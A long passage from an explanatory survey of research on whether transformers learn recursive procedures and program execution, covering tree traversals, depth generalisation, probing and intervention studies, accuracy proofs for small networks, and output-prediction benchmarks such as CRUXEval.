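A *preorder* traversal lists the value at the top, then everything on the left, then everything on the right, which gives a, c, t. An *inorder* traversal puts the top value in the middle and gives c, a, t. Its definition, with `++` for joining lists, is:

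```
inorder Leaf           = []
inorder (Branch v l r) = inorder l ++ [v] ++ inorder r
```

Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 20,000 random trees of depth 5 and 6 and tested them on 1,000 trees with unfamiliar shapes. The networks learned preorder traversal but failed completely at inorder traversal, although the two definitions differ only in where they put the node's value.

The reason is that the text of a tree already lists its values in preorder, so a network can leave out the brackets and empty leaves and copy the rest from left to right. Attention maps fit this explanation. Heads in the first layer attended to values and not brackets, and heads in the second attended to the next value to copy. For inorder, the network has to hold back the top value until it has finished the whole left side, which may contain many branches. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there is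 no clear shortcut for this without a stack, the list of unfinished calls that an ordinary program keeps.

They also split the traversals into smaller tasks. One step of an inorder traversal turns the tree above into this:

```
inorder (Branch 'c' Leaf Leaf) ++ ['a'] ++ inorder (Branch 't' Leaf Leaf)
```

Some networks learned to take one such step, and others learned to take two or three at once. The researchers studied how they did this with *activation patching*, which replaces the output of one attention head with its output from a run on a different input and measures how far the final answer shifts. The heads that mattered most tracked brackets. For a two-step reduction, the network removed two layers of brackets to find the value it needed. A three-step reduction also required attention to the output already written. Each network had learned a solution for a fixed number of steps,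 and none developed a general counter for depth. Adding layers, width or heads improved accuracy on larger trees, and Zhang and colleagues think that extra heads let a network handle brackets at more depths.

A later paper on search, *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), also found that the difficulty depends on where the needed information is. Transformers reliably learned breadth-first traversal, which visits a tree level by level, because the next node follows from the most recent token of a queue in the text. For depth-first traversal, they needed a rewritten trace that lists the children already visited, since this information is otherwise scattered. Even with that help, networks trained on a full backtracking search relied on clues from the search's history instead of checking its current state.

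*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) studies transformers that translate sentences into logical form. Like Zhang and colleagues' work with numbers, it makes a prediction from a reconstructed procedure. A network that represented grammar recursively would treat "the boy in the garden" as a single noun phrase, just like "the boy". If it could already handle sentences like "Ann gave the boy a book", it should also handle "Ann gave the boy in the garden a book". The researcher's analysis suggested that the network used flat patterns instead and would find such sentences hard, and the network failed on them completely.

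### Longer and deeper inputs

In one of the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to perform a single step of the successor function, such as replacing `s (X1 b)` with `X0 (s b)`. Networks with one or two layers did this with more than 99% accuracy, even on strings 18 to 20 tokens longer than any in training. Another possible remedy is therefore to repeat the step until no `s` remains, which would compute the whole function, provided that something outside the network runs the loop and stops it.

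*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) describes a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that was trained to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions with up to five operators and then tested on longer ones. Accuracy depended far more on nesting depth than on length. On average, its correlation was −0.92 with depth and −0.21 with length. Among expressions with ten operators, accuracy was 80% at depth 4 but fell to 62%, 54% and 51% at depths 5, 6 and 7, where guessing gives 50%.

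He attributes this to the fixed number of layers, arguing that each layer can resolve only one level of nesting. The network's internal predictions did become correct in later layers when the nesting was deeper. But networks with four and eight layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point at every depth, which is hard to explain if layers were the bottleneck. It seems more likely that the larger networks did not learn a deeper procedure because the training examples, which had at most five operators, did not require one. He also tested a system that uses one network to find the parts of a formula that are ready to evaluate and another to replace them with their values, then repeats the process on the shorter formula. This reduced the loss of accuracy at greater depths.

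Writing out every step in a chain of thought might solve the same problem, if networks learn to use the steps properly. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Its six-layer transformers evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Here double(2) gives 4, square(4) gives 16, which is cut to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

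One group of networks trained on complete traces, in which every earlier step stays visible. Another used a design from *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), in which special tokens mark calls and returns. When such a network reaches double(2), it opens a new context containing only that subproblem, solves it and returns only the answer. Both groups trained on the same runs, all with traces shorter than 595 tokens.

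| Length of trace, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Accuracy with isolated contexts | Accuracy with the complete trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| above 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

An accuracy of 10% is roughly what guessing among ten possible answers gives. A test within the training range would have found no difference between the two methods.

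Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with the complete trace can imitate one with isolated contexts by using a constant number of extra layers, so lack of capacity does not explain the collapse. They argue that training favours simple rules, and that a shortcut may be simpler than the intended rule. Suppose a learner is given every string of 0s and 1s up to four digits long and must accept those with one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits all the data and may be shorter to write down than the general rule, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

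A complete trace contains many such opportunities. For example, an inner call may return a value that happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, so the network can learn to copy it. Yang and colleagues prove that if a rule of this kind is strictly simpler than every rule that uses only the subproblem itself, it must fail on some subproblem from the training data once the surrounding text is removed. Isolated contexts prevent the network from learning such rules by hiding the surrounding text. They don't guarantee correct answers on new subproblems, and accuracy fell in the last row of the table because some individual contexts were longer than any in training.

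The proofs concern an idealised learner that always finds the shortest rule consistent with the data, and real training only resembles this process. The successor shortcut also fits this account imperfectly, because it contradicts 17 of the 131,072 training examples. A learner that had to fit every example would need to store those 17 as exceptions, but in practice so few errors add very little to a network's training loss.

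Other recent attempts to build recursion into the design have had mixed results. *Looped* transformers apply the same layers repeatedly. According to *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), this alone does not ensure that they work on longer problems. One looped design passed every test that required chaining functions from a library of eight, but failed the corresponding tests with a library of sixteen. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), the network rewrites a stack in its own context, with the local variables of each unfinished call written out as text.

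How well networks handle longer sequences also depends on the task. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) compares tasks in which a sequence of actions changes a state. When exactly one action led from any state to any other, networks trained on short sequences were nearly perfect on much longer ones. When several actions could lead from one state to the same next state, as with shuffles, the usable length grew only by a constant factor. The researchers extended this length in stages by having the network answer problems twice as long and then training it on those answers.

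A single network can combine a general method with a shortcut. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), a transformer learned to trace variables through 16-line programs, following at most four links from one variable to another. It remained accurate with up to 13 links if the answer was not on the first line. For first-line answers, it also used a crude rule tied to the training length, and its accuracy dropped in programs shorter or longer than 16 lines. Averaging accuracy over all the tests would hide this difference between first-line answers and the rest.

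### From small networks to large models

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the successor function. CodeT5, whose pretraining data included a lot of code, did better than T5, a general model with the same architecture. GPT-2 was nearly perfect on the training data but worse than the T5 models on new numbers. Pretraining therefore affected how well the models generalised, even though the fine-tuning data was the same.

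The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten examples of the successor function in a prompt, without any further training. GPT-4 did best in reverse order with each step written out, getting 45% correct on the first attempt, compared with 20% when it answered directly in the same setting. Neither model could state the correct recursive rules. When the researchers supplied the rules, the most common error was continuing after the last step, which made up 71% of GPT-4's errors.

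Writing out the steps lowered accuracy on tree traversals. On inorder traversals of depth 5, GPT-4 was right 50% of the time when it answered directly and 10% when it wrote the full reduction. For preorder, the figures were 100% and 80%. In their intermediate steps for inorder, the models often put the root value before the left subtree, which is the preorder rule. Both models are several generations old, so their scores are no guide to what current models can do.

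The small networks show that a transformer can be almost perfect on ordinary test data while using a procedure that omits one of the three cases in a function's definition. This failure does not depend on the network being small, and Yang and colleagues' results show that training on written steps can leave the same kind of gap.

The particular shortcuts are much less likely to carry over to large models. Even within one small design, reversing the digits produced a different procedure, and the learning rate affected how reliably the network followed it. A large decoder-only model differs in its architecture, its tokens and nearly all of its training data. It may also write out its reasoning, or run the code if it has the tools. The 2023 study therefore does not show that such a model cannot add one to 1111.

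The small studies also provide little evidence about the effect of size. He found no benefit from increasing the number of layers from four to eight, whereas Zhang and colleagues' tree networks improved as they grew, but both comparisons cover a tiny range of sizes by the standards of current models.

The method is also harder to apply to commercial models than the general lesson is. Zhang and colleagues could reconstruct a procedure because their networks had four layers and had learned one function with three main symbols. They also knew exactly how many numbers in the training data consisted only of 1s. Users of a commercial model usually cannot count the corresponding examples, so they have no direct way to tell which valid inputs were rare in training.

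## Evidence from inside the network

For networks larger than the successor models, researchers usually ask a narrower question than which procedure the network learned. They ask whether a model's *hidden states* contain the program's states, such as the current value of a variable, when it answers a question about a program, and whether the answer depends on this information. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a network holds for each position in the text after each layer.

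### What a probe leaves open

Researchers can use probes to look for the value of a variable, as Zhang and colleagues did for signs of recursion. A *linear* probe multiplies the numbers in a hidden state by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for each possible value. If the value with the highest score is usually correct on new programs, the hidden states contain enough information to recover the variable's value.

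However, the probe might be doing the computation itself. If a hidden state stored only the text of the program x = 2, y = x + 3, x = x * y, a powerful enough probe could still learn to execute it and output 5 as the value of y. Even if the hidden state does contain the value 5, later layers may not use it to compute the model's answer.

An *interchange intervention* tests whether the network uses the value. It is a form of activation patching in which researchers copy part of a hidden state from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a second program starts with x = 3, so that y is 6 and x ends as 18. The researchers copy only the part that seems to hold y from this program's run into the first program's run. If the network uses this part, it should answer 12, which is 2 × 6. Neither program ends with 12, so this answer would be hard to explain in any other way.

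The right part to copy is hard to find. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) points out that a language model has no named variables to switch and typically spreads a concept over many dimensions of the hidden state. Replacing a whole hidden state also disturbs the output for many reasons, so *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) counts a replacement as evidence only if the prediction moves towards the one that the new value implies. Its strictest test changes only the directions that the probe reads from.

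The variable-tracing transformer from *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* passed a test of this kind. In this network of 37.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the researchers found 10 components of the hidden states that encoded numbers and 26 that encoded variable names. Swapping only the number components had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87.08%. But their probing experiments suggest that the network could answer correctly while keeping only what it needed to look up a variable, not the complete program state that a debugger would show.

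### A model trained on grid-world programs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed an experiment to find out how much of a probe's result comes from the probe's own computation rather than from the model's internal states. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version had 8-by-8 grids, no loops or conditions, and five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

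A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next token in 500,000 training examples. Each example contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program, which had six to ten commands. After training, the model wrote a program that fitted all five pairs in 92.4% of 10,000 new cases.

The training text never showed the grid partway through a program. As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard executed it command by command and trained probes to predict, after each command, the robot's direction, its distance from the starting point along each axis, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They used a linear probe and small networks with one or two hidden layers, which can do more of the computation themselves. In the second half of the model's training, the probes' scores rose together with the share of the model's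 programs that were correct (r² between 0.82 and 0.90).

These scores could still come from probes that had learned to execute a list of commands stored in the hidden states. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean and ran the same programs under the new rules, which gave different program states. They then trained new probes to predict these states from the same hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, probes should learn the new rules about as easily as the old ones.

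| Meaning of the commands | Linear probe | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Left and right turns swapped | 57.3% | 76.7% | 80.6% |
| All five commands reassigned | 53.1% | 66.7% | 76.1% |

(Each score is the geometric mean of the accuracies for the three facts.)

Every probe did worse under the new rules, so the hidden states seem to reflect what the commands mean. The last row probably exaggerates the effect. After the reassignment, four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two in the original language, so its direction changes more often and is harder for any probe to predict. Swapping left and right is a fairer test because, obstacles aside, it produces a mirror image of the path. It lowered scores by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, although the loss grew as the model got better at writing programs. The strongest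 probe scored 76.1% even on rules that the model had never learned, so a high score means little without such a comparison.

The experiment changes the probe's labels but not the network. It gives evidence that the hidden states contain program states, but it does not test whether the model uses that information to choose the next command.

Jin and Rinard also conclude that the model represents states it has not reached yet, because probes could predict the robot's state one or two commands ahead. The evidence for this is weaker. Assuming that the robot's current state will not change gives the right answer 83.9% of the time for one command ahead and 75.6% for two, and only one of the six probe results is better (77.3% for two commands ahead). This comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage, since the baseline uses perfect knowledge of the current state. More recently, *Latent Programming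 Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) used linear probes to predict the outcome of edits that a coding agent made many steps later. Such a probe might succeed partly by detecting which tasks are hard.

### Two ways to track shuffled variables

The theory of transformers suggests several methods for tracking variables that change places. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) worked out what each method would look like inside a network and checked which ones trained networks use. They generated a million sequences, each with 100 shuffles of three or five objects. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 160 million parameters, to give the current arrangement after every shuffle.

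The networks consistently learned one of two algorithms. The *associative algorithm* is close to Liu and colleagues' construction, which composes stretches of the sequence that double in length from layer to layer. The *parity-associative algorithm* starts with a heuristic that finds the parity of the current arrangement, meaning whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it. A network can find this in a few layers by counting how many shuffles so far consist of an odd number of swaps. For five objects, this narrows 120 possible arrangements to 60. The network then identifies the correct one by composing stretches, as in the associative algorithm.

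To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues took pairs of sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They ran the network on both sequences, overwrote the hidden states of the first few positions at one layer with those from the other run, and checked whether the answer switched. The number of positions they had to overwrite to switch the answer would grow by one with each layer if the network applied one shuffle per layer, and would roughly double if it composed stretches of shuffles. They found the doubling pattern and no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

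Some networks also had a middle range in which overwriting produced an answer with the wrong parity. The last position had already received the parity from the early layers, so overwriting could change only the rest of the answer. Other tests sorted the networks into the same two groups. In the parity group, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers, and some attention heads attended mainly to odd shuffles. In the associative group, a probe could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all, and no such heads appeared.

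Li and colleagues caution that a network may show an algorithm's signature and still do something more complicated, so a missing signature can rule an algorithm out but a present one can't confirm it.

Networks using either algorithm were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the length of their training data, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond that. In associative networks, the parity and the full arrangement failed at the same length, whereas in parity-associative networks the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the step that supplies the rest of the arrangement. Parity-associative networks were generally less accurate on sequences longer than those in training. In one experiment that lengthened the training sequences in stages, associative networks trained on 25 shuffles could already handle 50, but parity-associative networks could not.

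The order of the training examples alone could determine which algorithm a network learned. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pretrained Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm, and Pythia models trained from scratch tended towards the other. Size made little difference among the models tested, some of which had more than 700 million parameters. Two networks can therefore have the same design, the same training data and near-perfect scores at the training length, yet fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues leave open whether pretrained models use either algorithm for ordinary text or code.

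### Answers that a model cannot use yet

In a more recent study, *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 24,300 short Python programs with single-digit results and gave them to 16 pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had to state the result immediately, with no chain of thought.

Two tests examined the hidden state at the last position in every layer. The first was a linear probe for the correct digit. The second copied the hidden state into another run of the same model, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. This second test shows whether the model itself can use the hidden state.

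In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model the researchers studied most closely, the probe could decode the correct digit an average of 10.7 layers (about 38% of the model's depth) before the model could use it. The other models had similar gaps, between 24% and 42% of their depth. A probe choosing among only ten digits will sometimes be right by chance, which would make the gap look longer, but the main findings held when the researchers required the probe to be correct at two or three layers in a row.

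A probe alone can miss a large drop in a model's performance. When the number of nested function calls rose from one to three, the share of programs for which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B formed a usable answer and kept it to the end fell from 61.1% to 2.5%. Yet the layers at which the probe first detected the correct digit barely changed.

Longer arithmetic caused a different failure. With four steps instead of two, the success rate fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, and in 47.5% of the programs the model had a usable correct answer at some layer and then lost it. Putting the lost answer back into a later layer corrected the model's output in 47.8% of cases on average across program types. This suggests that later layers had often overwritten a correct answer, though just over half of the cases stayed wrong.

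The study also compared loops with the same computation written out line by line. For example, this loop starts with a = 3 and b = 4 and leaves a at 5:

```
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1
```

The unrolled version of the loop repeats the second line four times. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached a usable answer more often for the loop than for the unrolled version, although the probe found the answer at similar layers in both. Part of each layer processes each position separately. The researchers took the output of this part in layers 25 and 26 from the loop run and copied it into the unrolled run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the score for the correct digit, compared with 29.5% when the copied output came from a random program. But it corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers, so the difference in these layers explains only some of the failures.

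These experiments give direct evidence that, for short programs with one-digit results, a model's hidden state can contain the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. A model that writes out its steps or runs the code may work quite differently.

### Proving how accurate a network is

Probes and interventions test a network on samples of inputs. Because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, researchers can also prove theorems about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for networks that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer, one attention head and 8,320 parameters, calculated from the dimensions in the paper. The researchers trained 151 of these networks, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

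There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. For each network, the theorem has this form:

```
(number of inputs answered correctly) / 64⁴  ≥  b
```

The proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights of any network of this design never returns more than that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of the calculation for the particular network, which gives the lower bound b. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

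The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and a list of every failure. Dijkstra allowed this exception to his remark about testing, and it would have exposed the successor networks' errors on numbers made only of 1s. But the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. A fifth number would multiply the inputs by 64, and four was the most the researchers could feasibly check exhaustively. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Exhaustive checking also proves nothing about inputs beyond the chosen length.

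Shorter proofs rely on knowing how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of one multiplies the weight by about 3.44, so 40 gets roughly 41 times as much weight as 37. The head then copies whatever it attends to, which works for all but the smallest numbers.

Because attention takes a weighted average, the proof does not have to cover every mixture of numbers. In the sequence 12, 25, 40, 31, the largest number is 40, and the network gives its answer from the position of the last number, 31. If the network is right on every sequence that contains 40, ends in 31 and has either only 12s or only 25s as its other numbers, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Proofs that use more of the interpretation do not need to check even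 these sequences individually, because they treat the attention pattern as a simple function of a number's size and assume the worst case for whatever that function leaves out.

| Proof | Operations, approximately | Proven accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the attention pattern as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
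| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how knowledge of the network can improve a bound at no extra cost. Suppose the proof needs the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only afford to look at two variables at a time. It is safe to minimise f and g separately, but the result may be far too low because it can combine two different values of y. If g depends mainly on y, the proof can move the average of g over z into the first term:

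```
min [f(x, y) + average of g(y, ·)]  +  min [g(y, z) − average of g(y, ·)]
```

Now y has a single value wherever it matters much, and only a small remainder gets the worst-case treatment.

Having to assume the worst case is also the main obstacle to larger proofs. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the individual errors were small, but the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way, which made the resulting bound worthless. In a network with many layers, such errors have many more opportunities to build up. The researchers suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the errors mostly cancel out in practice.

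Even a tight accuracy bound may not rule out failures on edge cases. A theorem that a successor network is at least 99.99% accurate on seventeen-digit numbers could be true even if the network failed on the number made only of 1s. The method also works for other input distributions, so researchers could give edge cases more weight, but they would have to know which inputs those are.

### Turning a network into ordinary code

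Another approach is to extract the learned algorithm and write it as a conventional program, to which ordinary verification tools apply. The interpretation of the max-finding networks, for instance, amounts to this:

```
def largest(numbers):
    return max(numbers, key=lambda n: 3.44 ** n)
```

It is easy to prove that this function always returns the largest number. But the networks it describes were wrong on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs on average, because of small irregularities in their weights that the code leaves out. A proof about extracted code therefore applies to the network only if someone also proves that the two agree, either by running both on every input or with a proof like the ones above.

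Automatic program extraction has been possible only for very small networks. Gross and colleagues mention work by Michaud and colleagues that synthesises programs from two-dimensional recurrent networks. For pretrained language models, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* examines which algorithm best explains their predictions about sequences generated by a hidden random process, and tests the candidates with probes and replacements.

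The size of network within reach depends heavily on how strong a conclusion the method supports:

| Method | Largest network | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, and copying hidden states into a prompt without the code (Chen, Guo and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | One-digit results of short Python programs |
| Copying the output of single components between runs (Chen, Guo and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | Loops and their unrolled versions |
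| Identifying which of two algorithms a network learned (Li and colleagues) | Over 700 million parameters | Shuffles of three objects |
| Proving a lower bound on accuracy, by exhaustive or shorter proofs (Gross and colleagues) | 8,320 parameters | Largest of four numbers |

The largest model in the first row has more than a million times as many parameters as the networks in the last.

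## Predicting the output of ordinary programs

The experiments on hidden states used short programs with one-digit results, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. People usually ask models about ordinary programs, with strings, lists and long loops, and the model can reason in writing before it answers. For these programs, most of the evidence comes from output prediction, which is easy to test because running the program gives the correct answer.

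Researchers were studying this task before large language models existed. In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever tested whether neural networks could learn to run small synthetic programs. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had language models write the values of a program's variables after every line, before giving the result. This *scratchpad*, a chain of thought in the form of an execution trace, produced more correct outputs than direct prediction, according to *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025).

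The standard benchmark is *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. They gave a language model the names of 69 built-in operations on strings, dictionaries and lists, and had it write about 102,000 functions that use them, along with inputs. They removed functions that were slow, random or heavy on arithmetic, then drew the 800 at random from the rest. A good programmer should be able to solve each in about a minute without taking notes.

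GPT-4 got 63% of the outputs right when it answered directly and 81% with a chain of thought. One of the functions it got wrong works like this:

```
def extend(items):
    for i in range(1 - len(items), 0):
        items.append(items[i])
    return items
```

On the list 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, the variable i runs from −4 to −1, and `items[i]` counts back from the end of a list that keeps growing:

| i | List before the step | Element appended |
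|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1 | 6 |
| −3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 | 3 |
| −2 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 | 6 |
| −1 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 | 6 |

GPT-4 appended 6, 1, 3, 1 instead, which are the last four elements of the original list. That would be correct if the loop read from an unchanged copy. Most loops don't modify the list they are reading, so the model seems to have taken a shortcut, although one wrong answer isn't enough to determine which procedure it followed.

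### Training on execution traces

The code in a model's training data shows what programs look like, but it rarely shows what happens when they run. Execution traces can fill this gap. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, trained the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on data that included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. One of the team's examples, with a variable renamed, is this function, called with a = 1 and b = 3:

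```
def f(a, b):
    t = a
    for i in range(b):
        t += t * i
    return t
```

Without the special markers and the opening call, the trace looks like this as training text:

```
{"a": 1, "b": 3}                              t = a
{"a": "..", "b": "..", "t": 1}                for i in range(b):
{"a": "..", "b": "..", "t": "..", "i": 0}     t += t * i
{"a": "..", "b": "..", "t": "..", "i": ".."}  for i in range(b):
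{"a": "..", "b": "..", "t": "..", "i": 1}     t += t * i
{"a": "..", "b": "..", "t": 2, "i": ".."}     for i in range(b):
{"a": "..", "b": "..", "t": "..", "i": 2}     t += t * i
{"a": "..", "b": "..", "t": 6, "i": ".."}     for i in range(b):
{"a": "..", "b": "..", "t": "..", "i": ".."}  return t

returns 6
```

The left side shows the program state and the right side shows the line about to run. Two dots mean a value has not changed. The model learns to predict both sides, so it has to work out which line comes next as well as what that line does.

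Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared several ways of writing traces by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on runs of about 300,000 functions. In the *full* scratchpad, the model writes every local variable after each line. In the *compact* one, it writes only the variables that changed. In the *dynamic* one, it is given only the current state and replaces it with the next, so the text does not grow with the length of the run. As in the isolated contexts that Yang and colleagues tested, the model has no access to the history, so the current state must contain everything it needs, including how far each loop has got. In a loop over the letters a, b, a, for example, the value "a" alone does not show whether the loop is at its first letter or its last.

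The researchers tested the models on CRUXEval and on just under 100 functions with nested loops from MBPP, another collection. Their runs are about seven times as long as those of the CRUXEval functions.

| What the model writes | CRUXEval | Functions with nested loops |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 49.3% | 47.3% |
| Full scratchpad | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| Compact scratchpad | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| Dynamic scratchpad, one line at a time | 73.3% | 73.1% |
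| Dynamic scratchpad, one bytecode instruction at a time | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| Dynamic scratchpad, 1 to 10 lines at a time | 60.8% | 43.0% |

(Bytecode instructions are the smaller operations into which Python translates each line.)

A small error rate per step adds up over a run. On CRUXEval, the line-by-line dynamic model got 96.3% of steps completely right, and its runs averaged about eight lines. If errors were independent, all eight steps would be right about 74% of the time, close to the 73.3% in the table.

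At that rate, a run of 1,000 lines would almost never succeed, but the same model completed much longer ones. On a function that simulates a four-bit counter, it made 14,055 correct predictions in a row and gave the right output. It was right on eight of nine inputs for this function, compared with one of nine for the model that writes only the output and four of nine for the full scratchpad. The counter repeats a few simple operations, so the model's error rate must depend heavily on the kind of step. Nine inputs are too few to estimate how often such long runs succeed.

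Training on traces improves output prediction much more than it improves other programming skills. To measure the effect of each kind of data, Meta's team trained several versions of a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. Adding traces raised CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real bugs in software projects, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. It rose to 22.1% when the team also added records of software agents at work. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues likewise found little benefit for writing code. Their best mix of traces raised the HumanEval score by 1.8 percentage points, and another mix lowered it by 3.

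A high score for generating or repairing programs is weak evidence that a model can say what a given program does. Gu and colleagues compared Code Llama 34B with WizardCoder 34B, a version of it that other developers had trained further on data from GPT models. WizardCoder scored 73.2% on HumanEval, up from 53.7%, but did not do significantly better on CRUXEval.

The finished Code World Model predicted 66.6% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when it had to answer immediately, 87.7% when it wrote a full trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned freely in natural language. Natural-language reasoning took an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for a trace. Before the last stage of training, which rewarded the model for correct solutions to programming and mathematics problems, traces had been more accurate than natural-language reasoning, with 87.3% correct compared with 83.3%.

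### Where written traces go wrong

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found that the Code World Model's errors mostly involved strings, which made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong answers. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also traced most of their models' errors on the benchmark to picking out characters by position and to basic string operations.

Rahmani tested a model on programs that only nest functions inside one another. When the values were data other than strings, such as numbers, lists or sets, the model got all 70 programs with five nested functions right. With string functions, its accuracy fell from 75% for two nested functions to 25% for five. The model was right 95.3% of the time on these string functions individually, so if its errors had been independent, its accuracy for five nested functions would have been about 79%.

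Rahmani attributes these errors to how text is split into tokens. The separator "-.", for example, is a single token when it stands alone. The string "a-.-.b" contains the separator twice, but its tokenised form does not contain that token, so a model that has to split the string at the separator cannot find it by looking for the same token. Each operation also changes the string and therefore its tokens, which may be why errors build up so quickly. The comparison varies the type of data but not the tokeniser, so it is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

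Rahmani tested the Code World Model on Python programs that shuffle five variables. The model wrote out the state after each line, which in theory is enough for a transformer to track the variables, but its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. It usually failed by writing a line that was not the next line of the program, which made every later state wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and the model only had to write the state, it was still 90% accurate after 128 shuffles.

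### Longer runs and states partway through

Scores on CRUXEval are now too high to separate the best models, and its functions are much shorter than most real programs. Chen and colleagues built a harder benchmark of 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. The programs include 340 solutions to difficult programming-contest problems (283 in Python and 57 in C++) and 30 textbook algorithms. The remaining 30 cases run a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, on different inputs.

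Each case has four tasks. In two, the model must give the program's final output, once for an input that gives a short run and once for an input that gives a longer one. In the other two, it must give the values of selected variables during the longer run, once at a fixed iteration inside a loop and once just after the loop ends. Models from four families answered without tools under seven settings, and the researchers graded 11,151 responses.

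The loop over a string S of zeros and ones, which prints 251502 for 1,002 alternating digits, is one of these cases. In condensed form, with new variable names, it looks like this:

```
zeros = ones = total = 0
for digit in S:
    if digit == '0':
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

The program takes every stretch of consecutive digits, combines the digits from left to right with the operation NAND, and counts the stretches that come out as 1. (NAND gives 0 if both digits are 1, and 1 otherwise.) After each digit, `zeros` and `ones` hold the number of stretches ending there that come out as 0 and as 1. A new digit 0 turns every earlier result into 1 and starts a new stretch with the value 0. A new digit 1 swaps the earlier results and starts a new stretch with the value 1. For the short input 00110:

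| Digit read | zeros | ones | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The longer input consists of 501 copies of 01, and its total can be computed without simulating all 1,002 iterations. The first pair of digits adds 2 to the total, the second adds 4, the third adds 6, and so on, so the total after k pairs is k(k + 1). For 501 pairs, this gives 501 × 502 = 251,502. The checkpoint inside the loop comes after 250 pairs and one more 0, which adds 500, so the total there is 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250.

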